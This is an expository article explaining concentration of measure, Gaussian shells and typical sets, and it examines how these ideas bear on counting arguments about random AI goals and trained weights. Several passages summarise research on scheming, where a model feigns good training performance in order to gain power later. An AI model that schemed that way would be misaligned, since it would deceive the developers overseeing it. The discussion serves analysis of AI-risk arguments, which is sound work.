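# High-dimensional concentration of measure and typical sets in arguments about random AI goals and weights

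## What is claimed about random goals and random weights

Several arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on a claim about almost all the goals an AI system could have, or almost all the ways of setting the numbers inside it. Mathematically, the possible goals and the possible settings each form a space with a very large number of dimensions. In such spaces, smoothly varying quantities tend to take nearly the same value on almost all random draws, a tendency called *concentration of measure*. Researchers have reasoned from random draws to two opposing conclusions about AI.

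The pessimistic conclusion is about goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants governments to halt progress towards superhuman AI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives one reason: "Most possible goals an ASI could exhibit would be very bad for us." ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. MIRI argues that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more matter, energy and control, that people depend on the same air, water, food and sunlight, and that people could build a rival system with different goals. It therefore expects even a goal that has nothing to do with humans to end in their extinction, without the system hating anyone, much as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site. MIRI also rejects the idea that not knowing the details justifies even odds, which it compares to giving a lottery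 ticket a 50% chance because it will either win or lose.

In its strongest form, the *goal claim* is that a goal drawn at random from the space of possible goals is almost surely incompatible with human survival. MIRI writes only that "most" possible goals are.

The optimistic conclusion concerns weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions and with enough training examples, a network whose weights are drawn at random from all the settings that fit the training data perfectly also makes no errors on new data, with probability 1. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo and colleagues, 2024) had already proved a limit on the error of a typical random network that classifies its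 training data perfectly. The *weight claim* is that a weight setting drawn at random from those that fit the training data is almost surely well behaved.

In these proofs, "well behaved" means only that the network gives right answers on fresh inputs from the same source as its training data. Participants in the debate about AI risk tend to use the phrase more broadly. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want, and they put the chance that future systems will spontaneously become deceivers of a certain kind at perhaps 0.1% or less.

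### Goals and networks as lists of numbers

In the simplest model, a goal is a list of values, one for each possible outcome. Suppose a machine can turn a plot of land into a garden, a car park or a pond. The goal (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) values the car park most, so a machine that pursues this goal competently will build a car park. With three outcomes, a goal is a point in a three-dimensional *goal space*. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe the world, there are 2^300 possible outcomes, and goal space has 2^300 dimensions, or about 2 × 10^90.

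*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), states that people will flourish only if flourishing people are part of the most preferred outcome that the AI can reach. If the AI places a modest positive value on human life but prefers an outcome without people, humanity does not get a modest share of the future. The page therefore describes the right kind of caring as "a narrow target".

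A neural network is also a list of numbers, called weights. The network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple fixed function, and repeats this layer after layer to produce an output. Pythia 31M, a small language model, has about 31 million weights, so each version of it is a point in a *parameter space* of about 31 million dimensions. The largest current systems have billions or trillions of weights.

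Developers start with random weights and adjust them automatically to reduce the *training loss*, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. A common choice is the average squared difference between output and answer, which is zero when the fit is perfect. *Gradient descent* calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples at each step.

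A low training loss does not guarantee success on anything else, since a network could memorise the examples. *Generalisation* is good performance on data that played no part in training. Yoshida and colleagues define the generalisation error as the expected loss over all the inputs that the data source could produce, whereas the training error is the average loss over the training examples. Modern networks usually have far more weights than they need to fit the training data, so a vast number of weight settings bring the training loss to zero. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that some of those settings generalise and others do not, yet SGD routinely finds ones that do. Most researchers credit an implicit bias in SGD itself. The rival explanation, the *volume hypothesis*, is that settings that generalise fill much more of the parameter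 space that fits the data, so SGD tends to end up at one of them.

### Scheming and the counting argument

Training sets a network's weights, and those weights must encode whatever goal the network has. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on deception by AI systems, examines whether good performance in training might come from a bad goal. Carlsmith calls a model a *schemer* if it understands how its developers are training it and performs well specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. A model that seeks high reward for its own sake is not a schemer. Belrose and Pope consider it very unlikely that schemers would emerge spontaneously.

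If a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins and is not a schemer, its goal has to be rather specific: gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time. Any of these goals would give it the same reason to collect coins now, because its developers might change it if it performed badly.

The *counting argument* is that far more goals would lead a model to score well in training by scheming than in any other way, so, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

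Carlsmith states this strict version without quite endorsing it. He is persuaded more by a looser "hazy counting argument", which holds that there seem to be so many ways to end up with a high-scoring schemer that the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model that understands its own situation and is trained with the standard methods of 2023.

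Many motives can also fit the same behaviour when an AI isn't scheming. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to …*, another companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI learns to paint a barn red. It might have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely for a jumble of things. All of these motives produce a red barn, and they lead to different behaviour only when the circumstances change.

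### What "most" means

Counting works for lottery tickets because there are finitely many and each has the same chance. There are infinitely many possible goals with real-number values and, in theory, infinitely many weight settings, although a computer can represent only finitely many of those settings. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that his argument needs "an actual measure rather than a 'count'".

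A *measure* assigns a size or a probability to regions of a space, and so determines what "most" means there. For example, a county of 100 square kilometres might have 10,000 residents, with 1,000 in a town covering 1 square kilometre, 9,000 on farmland covering 90, and none on a lake covering the remaining 9. Area is one measure on this county, and it gives the town a share of 1% and the lake 9%. Another measure is the probability that a randomly chosen resident lives in a given region, which is 10% for the town and 0% for the lake.

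*Density* is probability per unit of volume at a point (per unit of area, on a flat map). It is 0.1 per square kilometre in the town and 0.01 on the farmland. *Mass* is the total probability of a region, roughly its density times its volume. The town has a mass of 0.1 and the farmland 0.9. The *mode* is the point of highest density or, where the outcomes are separate items, the single most probable one. Here the mode is in the town, but a random resident is more likely to live on the farmland, because it has ninety times the area and only ten times lower density.

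The volume factor in the product can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. On a map, a region twice as wide in both directions covers four times the area. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives the general rule for networks, that a low-loss region twice as wide along each of N weights has 2^N times the volume. For Pythia 31M, N would be about 31 million.

"Almost surely" also has an exact sense in mathematics. An event happens almost surely if the exceptions have measure zero, though exceptions may still exist. For example, a line across a map contains infinitely many points but has no area. Yoshida and colleagues use "with probability 1" in this strict sense. They mean that badly generalising settings may still exist among those that fit, but a random draw has zero probability of picking one. Most writers on AI goals mean something looser, that the exceptions are such a small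 share that they hardly matter.

### The space, the measure and the step to training

An "almost all" claim about AI therefore has three parts: the space being sampled, the measure on that space, and the inference from "most of the measure" to "what training will produce". Any one of these could be wrong even if the other two are right.

Even writers on the same side consider different spaces of goals. MIRI's sentence covers every goal that a superintelligence could have. Carlsmith's counting argument covers only goals that earn high reward in training, and he grants that the space of possible goals "isn't very well-defined". The claim about weights also needs its restriction to settings that fit the data, because a network with weights drawn without that restriction almost never does anything useful. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) calculated in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained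 Neural Network at Random* that randomly initialized weights have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of giving a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M. It also matters that the draw is over weights rather than behaviours. Belrose and Pope's parody of the counting argument counts behaviours, and by that count nearly every network that fits its data should fail on new data.

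Yoshida and colleagues narrow the space further. In their *teacher-student* setting, a fixed function (the teacher) generates the training answers without noise, and the network can reproduce this function exactly. The number of examples they require is at most the dimension of the parameter space, minus the dimension of the set of settings that reproduce the teacher, plus one. If a network has 1,000 weights and the settings that reproduce the teacher form a 900-dimensional set, 101 examples are enough.

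Proponents of the goal claim often don't say which measure they use. They could count every list of values equally, or count goals with short descriptions more heavily. These measures may give different answers, as in Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century example in which three ways to draw a "random" chord of a circle yield three different probabilities. For networks, there are candidates that are more natural. Pakman and colleagues studied networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, and gave each combination the same probability. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, hence 2^75,958 combinations. Scherlis and Belrose allow either a uniform measure or a Gaussian one, the bell curve from which developers commonly draw the initial weights. They had a practical reason to include the Gaussian. In a test with images of handwritten digits, some pixels were never used, so the weights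 attached to them could take any value without changing the network's behaviour. The region of equivalent networks therefore had infinite volume. A Gaussian measure has a total of 1, so the measure of every region is finite.

A claim that holds with probability 1 is less sensitive to the choice of distribution than one that holds with probability 99.9%. Yoshida and colleagues allow any distribution that has a density over the fitting settings, because no density, however lopsided, can assign positive probability to a set of zero volume. But a lopsided enough density could put nearly all of the probability in a region with 0.1% of the volume.

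The arguments about goals and weights look most alike when they are applied to training. *Superintelligence’s goals are likely to be random* argues that a sufficiently capable system that knows it is in training will earn the highest reward it can whatever its final goal, because otherwise training would change that goal. Two such systems with different goals then get the same reward, so the gradient with respect to the goal is zero and training doesn't push the goal in any direction. The essay allows that the result may still favour goals with shorter descriptions.

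Carlsmith is cautious about this step. He notes that factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. In a made-up example, he considers 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining candidates, 100 extra steps make up the difference, and a large training run has many more steps than that. He also doubts that individual goals are the right thing to count if training favours one class of models over another. For example, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for each Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is weak evidence of where he had dinner.

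For weights, the step is a claim about how the optimiser samples. Scherlis and Belrose describe a strong form, in which the probability that training ends at a setting θ is proportional to ρ(θ) × exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the density of the measure at θ before training and L is the loss. Settings with equal loss would differ in probability only because of their prior density. They think this is probably false of real networks and prefer a weaker form, in which training favours low-loss regions in proportion to their measure but need not sample proportionally within each one. Both forms go beyond what Pakman and colleagues mean by the volume hypothesis, which is only that well-generalising settings fill most of the volume at zero training error. That hypothesis could be true even if volume had no effect on where SGD ends up, and trained networks could generalise well without it if SGD were biased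 towards a small region of well-generalising settings.

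## Why the most probable point in a high-dimensional space is not typical

In the county example, most residents live away from the mode because the larger area there more than makes up for the lower density. In many dimensions, the larger volume away from the mode can exceed what is needed to offset the lower density by a much greater factor. When it does, a random draw almost never lands near the mode. The standard example is the Gaussian distribution.

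### The Gaussian shell

A *standard Gaussian* in d dimensions is a list of d independent random numbers, each drawn from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread. The probability density is highest at the centre, where all d numbers are zero, and falls off equally in every direction.

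To find how far from the centre a draw lands, start with its squared length, which by Pythagoras's theorem is the sum of its squared coordinates:

|X|² = X₁² + X₂² + … + X_d²

Each square has mean 1, so the sum has mean d. The average fourth power of a standard Gaussian number is 3, so each square has variance 3 − 1 = 2. The squares are independent, so their variances add up to 2d. The sum has a *chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom*. Its standard deviation, √(2d), grows much more slowly than its mean. With 100 dimensions the squared length is about 100, give or take 14, and with 10,000 dimensions it is about 10,000, give or take 141.

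The length itself is therefore close to √d. A small change in a number near d changes its square root by about 1/(2√d) times as much, so the spread of the length is about √(2d) / (2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.7, whatever the value of d. Nearly all draws have a length within a few units of √d, so they lie in a *thin shell* around the centre that becomes thinner relative to its radius as d grows. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, simulated 100 draws for each of several values of d. The average length was 10.10 in 100 dimensions, 100.03 in 10,000 and 1000.03 in a million, and the variance of the length never rose above 0.54.

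The shell forms even though the density there is very low. At distance r from the centre, the density is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so at r = √d it is lower than at the centre by a factor of e^(d/2). But the amount of space at distance r grows as r^(d−1), just as the circumference of a circle grows as r and the surface of an ordinary sphere as r². The probability of landing at distance r is proportional to the product,

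r^(d−1) × exp(−r²/2),

which peaks at r = √(d−1). For d = 1 the peak is at the centre. For any larger d, the product is zero at the centre itself, because there is no room there.

| Dimensions | Distance √d | Spread of the length | Density at the centre, as a multiple of density at √d | Probability of landing within 1 of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 68% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.71 | 5 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^−80 |
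| 10,000 | 100 | 0.71 | 3 × 10^2171 | 10^−17,831 |

Most of a normal distribution's mass lies near the mode in one dimension, but almost all of it lies far from the mode in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, about 84% of draws from a standard normal distribution are between 9 and 11 from the centre, and more than 99% are between 8 and 12. The density at the centre is about 5 × 10^21 times the density at distance 10, but a ball of radius 10 has 10^100 times the volume of a ball of radius 1. In 10,000 dimensions, about 99.5% of draws are between 98 and 102 from the centre.

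How rare are the exceptions? A standard technique, Chernoff's method, bounds the probability of a large sum by averaging an exponential of it. For the chi-square distribution it gives

P(|X| ≥ s√d) ≤ (s² e^(1−s²))^(d/2) for s > 1,

and the same bound holds for P(|X| ≤ s√d) when s is between 0 and 1. Writing s as 1 ± t/√d and simplifying gives a bound that does not involve the dimension at all:

P(the length differs from √d by t or more) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/2).

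Fewer than 8 draws in a million have a distance from the origin that differs from √d by 5 or more. A difference of 5 is a twentieth of √d in 10,000 dimensions and a two-hundredth in a million dimensions.

The low mass near the mode, the point of highest density, can cause trouble in practice. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a computer method for drawing samples, moves a point as if it were a rolling particle, then accepts or rejects the new position partly by comparing densities. In *HMC fails when you initialize at the mode* (2024), the statistician Bob Carpenter tests a colleague's claim that HMC fails if it starts at the mode, and confirms it for a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions. Every move from the mode leads to lower density, and in high dimensions the density drops quickly. Carpenter had never noticed the problem because Stan, the statistical software he helps develop, adjusts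 its sampler during warm-up.

### Balls, cubes and other convex shapes

A Gaussian's mass concentrates in a shell because density falls with distance from the centre while the available volume grows. If the density is constant, only the volume matters, and in high dimensions most of the mass lies near the outer boundary. For a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, shrinking the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by 0.99^d. In three dimensions, this leaves about 97% of the volume. In 100 dimensions it leaves only 37%, so a point chosen uniformly at random from the original ball has a 63% chance of lying in the outermost 1% of the radius. In 10,000 dimensions, the fraction left is about 2 × 10^−44. Wegner applies the same argument to any shape that contains a straight path from its centre to each of its points, since shrinking such a shape towards its centre keeps it inside the original.

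How much of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies in its corners depends on what counts as a corner. Carpenter (2017), in the Stan tutorial *Typical Sets and the Curse of Dimensionality*, calculates that the largest ball that fits inside a ten-dimensional cube fills only 0.2% of it, and concludes that all the volume is in the corners. Wegner concludes that the corners hold almost none of it. Both calculations are correct, because Carpenter counts everything outside the ball as corner, while Wegner counts only points close to a corner in every coordinate. Few points meet Wegner's definition because a random point almost always has some coordinates near the middle of their range.

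Many distributions whose coordinates depend on each other also concentrate in thin shells. A distribution is *log-concave* if the logarithm of its density never curves upwards and the region where the density is positive is convex (it has no dents or holes). Gaussians are log-concave, and so is the uniform distribution on any convex body. In *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, Klartag and Lehec (2025) proved that every log-concave distribution has a thin shell once centred and rescaled so that every direction has variance 1. The shell's width is at most a constant that doesn't depend on the dimension or the distribution. Mathematicians had been working on this conjecture for more than two decades.

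*Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality* (Chen and Klartag, 2026) gives the best possible constant, with a proof that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found in response to Chen's prompts. In n dimensions, the variance of the squared length is at most 8n. It is 2n for the Gaussian, 0.8n for a cube, and 8n for independent exponential variables, which have a long tail on one side. At least 92% of any such distribution therefore lies within 10 units of the sphere of radius √n. In a million dimensions, that is within 1% of the radius.

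### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

The same competition occurs without geometry. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, and it has a 90% chance of landing heads each time. The most probable sequence is all heads, because heads is more likely than tails on each toss. Its probability is 0.9^100, about 2.7 in 100,000.

A particular sequence with exactly ten tails has probability 0.9^90 × 0.1^10, or 7.6 × 10^−15, which is about 3.5 billion times smaller than the probability of all heads. But there are 1.7 × 10^13 ways to place ten tails among 100 tosses, and together these sequences have a probability of about 13%.

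| Tails | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Their total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10^−5 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10^−10 | 7.5 × 10^7 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10^−15 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 13% |
| 15 | 1.3 × 10^−19 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 2.2 × 10^−24 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 0.1% |

The probability of a single sequence corresponds to density, and the number of sequences corresponds to volume. Together, the sequences with 5 to 15 tails have about 94% of the probability. Carpenter simulated a million runs of 100 tosses with a slightly fairer coin, which lands heads 80% of the time, and no run had more than 96 heads.

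All heads is the most probable sequence, but the most probable number of tails is ten. So whether the mode looks typical depends on whether we consider individual sequences or groups of sequences with the same number of tails. People who expect "about ten tails" have already grouped the sequences this way, usually without noticing.

### Typical sets and equipartition

Information theory has a precise concept for the sequences that a source actually produces. The *information content* of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p), measured in bits, so rarer outcomes contain more information. *Entropy*, written H, is the average information content. For one toss of the 90% coin,

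H = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

For 100 tosses the entropy is 46.9 bits. In his textbook chapter *The Source Coding Theorem*, MacKay (2003) prints fifteen random sequences from such a source. They contain between 7 and 16 of the rarer symbol, so their information content ranges from 37.3 to 65.9 bits. The most probable sequence has an information content of only 15.2 bits.

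Because the tosses are independent, the probability of a sequence is a product, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per toss. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms almost always comes close to H when the sequence is long. This result is called the *asymptotic equipartition property*: nearly all long sequences of independent draws have a log-probability per draw close to −H. The *typical set* consists of the sequences for which this holds within some chosen tolerance β,

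| (1/N) × log₂(1/P(x)) − H | < β,

where N is the number of draws and P(x) is the probability of the sequence x.

With 100 tosses and MacKay's tolerance of 0.29 bits per toss, the typical set contains every sequence with between 1 and 19 tails. These make up about one in 7 billion of all possible sequences, yet they have 99.8% of the probability. All heads is just outside the set, because its information content is 0.15 bits per toss, 0.32 below the average. That gap stays the same however long the sequence is, while random fluctuations in information content per toss shrink in proportion to 1/√N. With 1,000 tosses, MacKay can therefore reduce the tolerance to 0.09. The typical set then contains the sequences with 72 to 128 tails and still has about 99.7% of the probability.

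Members of the typical set have similar log-probabilities per draw, but their probabilities can differ greatly. In the set for 100 tosses, a sequence with 1 tail is about 10^17 times as probable as one with 19. MacKay warns against taking "equipartition" to mean that the members are all about equally probable.

The typical set also differs from the smallest set that has most of the probability. We can build the smallest set by ranking all the sequences by probability and adding them from the top until the total is high enough. The all-heads sequence goes in first, followed by the 100 sequences with one tail. Stopping after the sequences with 15 tails gives a total of 96%. This *high-probability set* contains the mode by construction. For long sequences, both sets have roughly 2^(NH) members, and almost all of the probability is in their overlap.

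For the Gaussian, the smallest high-probability set is a solid ball around the centre, and the typical set is the ball's outer layer. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 12 contains more than 99% of the mass. Cutting out an inner ball of radius 8 removes the most probable point but only about 0.2% of the mass. So a region can contain the most probable point and nearly all the mass, even though draws from it almost never land near that point.

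With few dimensions, the typical set can include the mode. In *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020), Andrew Gelman gives the example of a standard Gaussian in ten dimensions. The average log-density, using natural logarithms, is −14.18, and the log-density at the mode is −9.19. The set of points whose log-density is within 5 of the average contains 97% of the draws, but it also includes the mode. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the log-density at the mode exceeds the average by d/2, and the standard deviation of the log-density is √(d/2). The log-density at the mode is therefore √(d/2) standard deviations above the average, which is 2.2 for ten dimensions, 7 for a hundred and 71 for ten thousand. Gelman notes that ten-dimensional problems come up in applications.

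### Changing coordinates moves the mode

The mode of a distribution over discrete outcomes, such as coin sequences, depends only on the distribution, but the mode of a continuous density also depends on the choice of coordinates.

Suppose the logarithm of a price follows a standard Gaussian. The mode of the logarithm is 0, which corresponds to a price of 1, but the density of the price itself peaks at about 0.37, where the logarithm is −1. Taking exponentials stretches the upper part of the scale and squeezes the lower part, and density rises where points are squeezed together. In general, the new density equals the old one divided by the local stretching factor, called the Jacobian determinant. Probabilities do not change with the scale, so the price has a 50% chance of being below 1 on either one.

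With 100 independent prices, the mode on the price scale is the point where every logarithm equals −1. It lies √100 = 10 from the old centre, exactly the radius of the thin shell, but it still doesn't resemble a random draw. The average of 100 independent logarithms has a standard deviation of 0.1, so an average of −1 is ten standard deviations below the expected value of 0.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under weak conditions, some continuous and reversible change of coordinates turns a distribution into the uniform distribution on a cube. The density is then the same everywhere in the cube, so there is no single mode, and every point passes a test for typicality. They also construct coordinates in which the points have almost any chosen ranking by density, including the reverse of the original. They conclude that software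 that flags unusual data by its low density relies on unstated assumptions about the right coordinates, even when its model of the data is perfect.

The typical set has the same weakness because its definition uses the density. Gelman shows that replacing each coordinate of his ten-dimensional Gaussian with its exponential changes which points belong to the set. A commenter on his post points to another definition, which measures density relative to a fixed reference distribution. This definition gives the same set in any coordinates, but someone has to choose the reference distribution.

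A neural network's most probable weight setting depends on the coordinates used to describe the weights. Changing coordinates does not change the probability that a random network has some property, as long as the probability distribution is translated correctly. Drawing uniformly in the new coordinates instead means choosing a different measure.

### When the mass does not form a shell

The derivation of the Gaussian shell assumed that the coordinates are independent and all have the same scale. *Typicality, entropy and the generalization of statistical mechanics* (2024) points out that concentration in physics also relies on strict conditions, such as parts that interact only weakly and are almost independent.

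The shell can spread out when coordinates have very different scales. Suppose that one of 10,000 independent Gaussian coordinates has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate dominates the distance from the centre, which therefore varies almost as much as it would in one dimension. The root-mean-square distance is about 1,005, but roughly 9% of draws are within 150 of the centre. The log-density is still concentrated because it depends on each coordinate divided by its own standard deviation. In these rescaled coordinates, the draws lie in a thin shell, which is a very long ellipsoid in the original space. Milder differences in scale have little effect. If half the coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and half have a standard deviation of 2, many coordinates still contribute to the distance, and their fluctuations average out.

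Dependence between coordinates can put much more probability near the centre. Suppose a point's direction is drawn uniformly at random in d dimensions, and its distance from the centre is drawn separately, as the absolute value of a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation √d. Every coordinate of the point has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated, just as in the standard Gaussian. But all the coordinates depend on the same random distance, and about 8% of draws land within a tenth of √d from the centre, however large d is. For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the proportion is 2 × 10^−80. Klartag and Lehec's theorem does not apply here because the density at the centre is infinite whenever d is greater than 1.

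Coins can behave the same way. Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of fair coins and two-headed coins, and someone takes out one coin and tosses it 100 times. The tosses are dependent because they all use the same coin. All heads is again the most probable sequence, but here it comes up half the time.

A distribution can also have several peaks of very different widths. Radford Neal, a statistician who wrote a standard reference on HMC, raises this case in the comments on Gelman's post. For example, a 100-dimensional distribution could be an equal mixture of two well-separated Gaussians, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the draws come from each, but the density at a usual draw from the narrow one is 10^100 times as high as at a usual draw from the broad one. The average log-density falls midway between the two groups, at a value that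 almost no draw has. A typical set centred on that average would contain almost no draws unless its tolerance were wide enough to reach both groups. Neal points out that a sampler will seldom cross from the narrow peak to the broad one, because the density there is so much lower.

So a large number of dimensions is not enough to make the mode unrepresentative. There must also be many contributions that vary more or less separately, with none of them dominating, or a substitute condition such as log-concavity must hold. The number of dimensions does not determine whether a distribution over goals or trained networks meets such a condition.

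### Random strings and short programs

All sequences of 100 fair coin tosses are equally probable. Each is a mode and has exactly the average log-probability, so the typical set contains all of them, including 100 heads in a row. But nearly all of the sequences, unlike 100 heads, have no description much shorter than the sequence itself.

If heads and tails are written as the bits 1 and 0, there are 2^n possible strings of n bits. A compression scheme must give each string its own description, which is also a string of bits. There are only 2^(n−k) − 1 descriptions with fewer than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k can be shortened by more than k bits. For example, no scheme can shorten even one string in a million by more than 20 bits, however long the strings are. Strings that cannot be shortened appreciably are called *incompressible*. A typical draw from the uniform distribution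 is incompressible because so few strings are simple.

Shannon's source coding theorem, which MacKay proves using the typical set, states that N independent draws with entropy H each can be compressed to slightly more than NH bits with a negligible risk of losing information. Compressing them to fewer than NH bits will almost certainly lose information. Long records of a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time can therefore be compressed to about 47% of their length, while records of a fair coin cannot be compressed.

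The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it in some fixed programming language. One can draw programs instead of treating all strings equally, giving each program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. A string's weight is then the total weight of all the programs that print it.

Suppose that in some language the program "print a million zeros" takes 20 bits, while "print exactly what follows" takes 20 bits plus the million bits to be printed. The first program gives the all-zero string a weight of at least 2^−20. The second gives each of the 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit strings a weight of 2^−1,000,020, and these weights also add up to 2^−20. So the short program gives one simple string as much weight as bit-by-bit printing gives all the strings combined. Under the uniform distribution, the all-zero string would have a probability of only one in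 2^1,000,000.

Under such a *simplicity prior*, the probability of the mode need not shrink as the strings get longer. Incompressible strings still have some probability, since the programs that copy them out have some weight. The distribution is a mixture of a few simple strings with high probability and an immense number of complicated strings with low probability, much like the bag with two kinds of coin. Conclusions drawn from typical strings under a uniform distribution need not hold under this one, and the same is true of goals if simpler ones are more likely.

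### The dispute over the concept

Statisticians who use the same mathematics disagree about whether "typical set" is a helpful idea. Developers of Stan often describe the typical set as the region a sampler has to find and explore. Gelman, who also works on Stan, wrote his post because statements about the set seemed to him to contradict each other. The textbook definition concerns long sequences of independent draws, while Stan's developers apply the term to a single draw with many coordinates.

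Some commenters on the post saw no use for the concept. One of them, Al, listed several points in ten dimensions that have exactly the average log-density, such as (√10, 0, 0, …, 0) and (−1, −1, …, −1). He found nothing else notable about them, and he had deliberately picked some that were odd in other respects. His objection matters for any argument about typical goals or typical networks, because a point can have an average log-probability and still be very unusual in other ways. A particular point in the typical set therefore doesn't necessarily resemble a random draw.

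Another commenter, Carlos, objected to the word "concentrates". A draw from a Gaussian is still more likely to land in a small region around the mode than in any other region of the same size. The rest of the mass is spread over a vastly larger space, where points can be very different from each other. He compared this to England, where most people live outside London but it would be bizarre to say that the population is concentrated outside London. He also thought that the term misleads newcomers into believing they should sample from some mysterious set, when they only need to sample from the distribution.

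Carpenter replied that the concept is meant to stop people from treating points near the mode as representative. Samples chosen there have high density, but they give wrong answers for averages over the whole distribution, such as the average distance from the centre. A contributor to the Stan forum, in a thread with the same title as Gelman's post, adds that HMC never calculates a typical set. The contributor uses the concept to explain why random draws seem to be repelled from the mode and why extra information about the area around it doesn't help a sampler.

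Gelman would rather talk directly about the distribution of the log-density. One can tell users that a sampler must first reach points whose log-density is close to the average, instead of saying that it must first reach the typical set. He thinks that most of what Stan's developers had said about typical sets was "vaguely correct", and that he had missed a precise definition.

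## Why nearly all high-dimensional draws share the same properties

The length of a Gaussian draw, the average of its coordinates, its largest coordinate, and its distance to any fixed point all come out nearly the same every time. None of these quantities changes quickly as the point moves. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if moving the point by a distance r never changes the function's value by more than L × r. Length has a constant of 1, because a step of length r can change a vector's length by at most r. The average of d coordinates has a constant of 1/√d, so it changes much more slowly.

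### Concentration for Lipschitz functions

Let f be any function with Lipschitz constant 1, and let m be its median over draws X from a standard Gaussian. In his lecture slides, Aubrun (2020), in *Gaussian concentration*, gives a bound of ½ exp(−t²/2) on the probability that f exceeds m by more than t. The same bound applies below the median, so

P(|f(X) − m| > t) ≤ exp(−t²/2).

For a function with constant L, the right-hand side becomes exp(−t²/(2L²)).

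The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. At most 1.1% of draws have a value of f more than 3 from the median, and at most 4 in a million have a value more than 5 from it. The distance between draws, however, grows with the dimension. Two independent draws in 10,000 dimensions are about √20,000 ≈ 141 apart, so the Lipschitz condition allows their values of f to differ by about 141, but the values almost always lie within a few units of each other.

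Points drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere of radius 1 behave in the same way. There the bound is

P(|f(X) − m| > ε) ≤ exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

On a sphere in 10,000 dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 differs from its median by more than 0.05 at fewer than 4 points in a million. *The thin shell theorem and the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Klartag, 2025) describes this in terms of sampling. Such a function may well range from 0 to 1 over the whole sphere, but in d dimensions its values at five random points will differ by only about 1/√d.

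Concentration does not require independent coordinates. On a sphere, the coordinates depend on each other, since their squares must add up to a fixed total. Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025) gives similar theorems for random permutations, random rotations, and points drawn uniformly from a cube or a ball. It also covers random strings of n bits, where a function with Lipschitz constant 1 varies by only about 1/√n if the distance between two strings is the fraction of positions where they differ.

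### Random directions are almost perpendicular

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose one direction is fixed and the other is drawn uniformly at random in d dimensions. Rotating the coordinate axes does not change the random direction's distribution, so we can point the first axis along the fixed direction. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1.

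That coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, so that average is 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of exactly 1/√d.

| Dimensions | Spread of the cosine | Range that contains 95% of angles | Probability of a cosine beyond ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 18° to 162° | 90% |
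| 100 | 0.1 | 79° to 101° | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 89.9° to 90.1° | less than 10^−2171 |

Two random vectors in a ball of radius 1 are therefore nearly perpendicular, and both have a length close to 1. Tang (2024), in *Machine Learning*, points out that they are about √2 apart by Pythagoras's theorem, so most points are at similar distances from each other.

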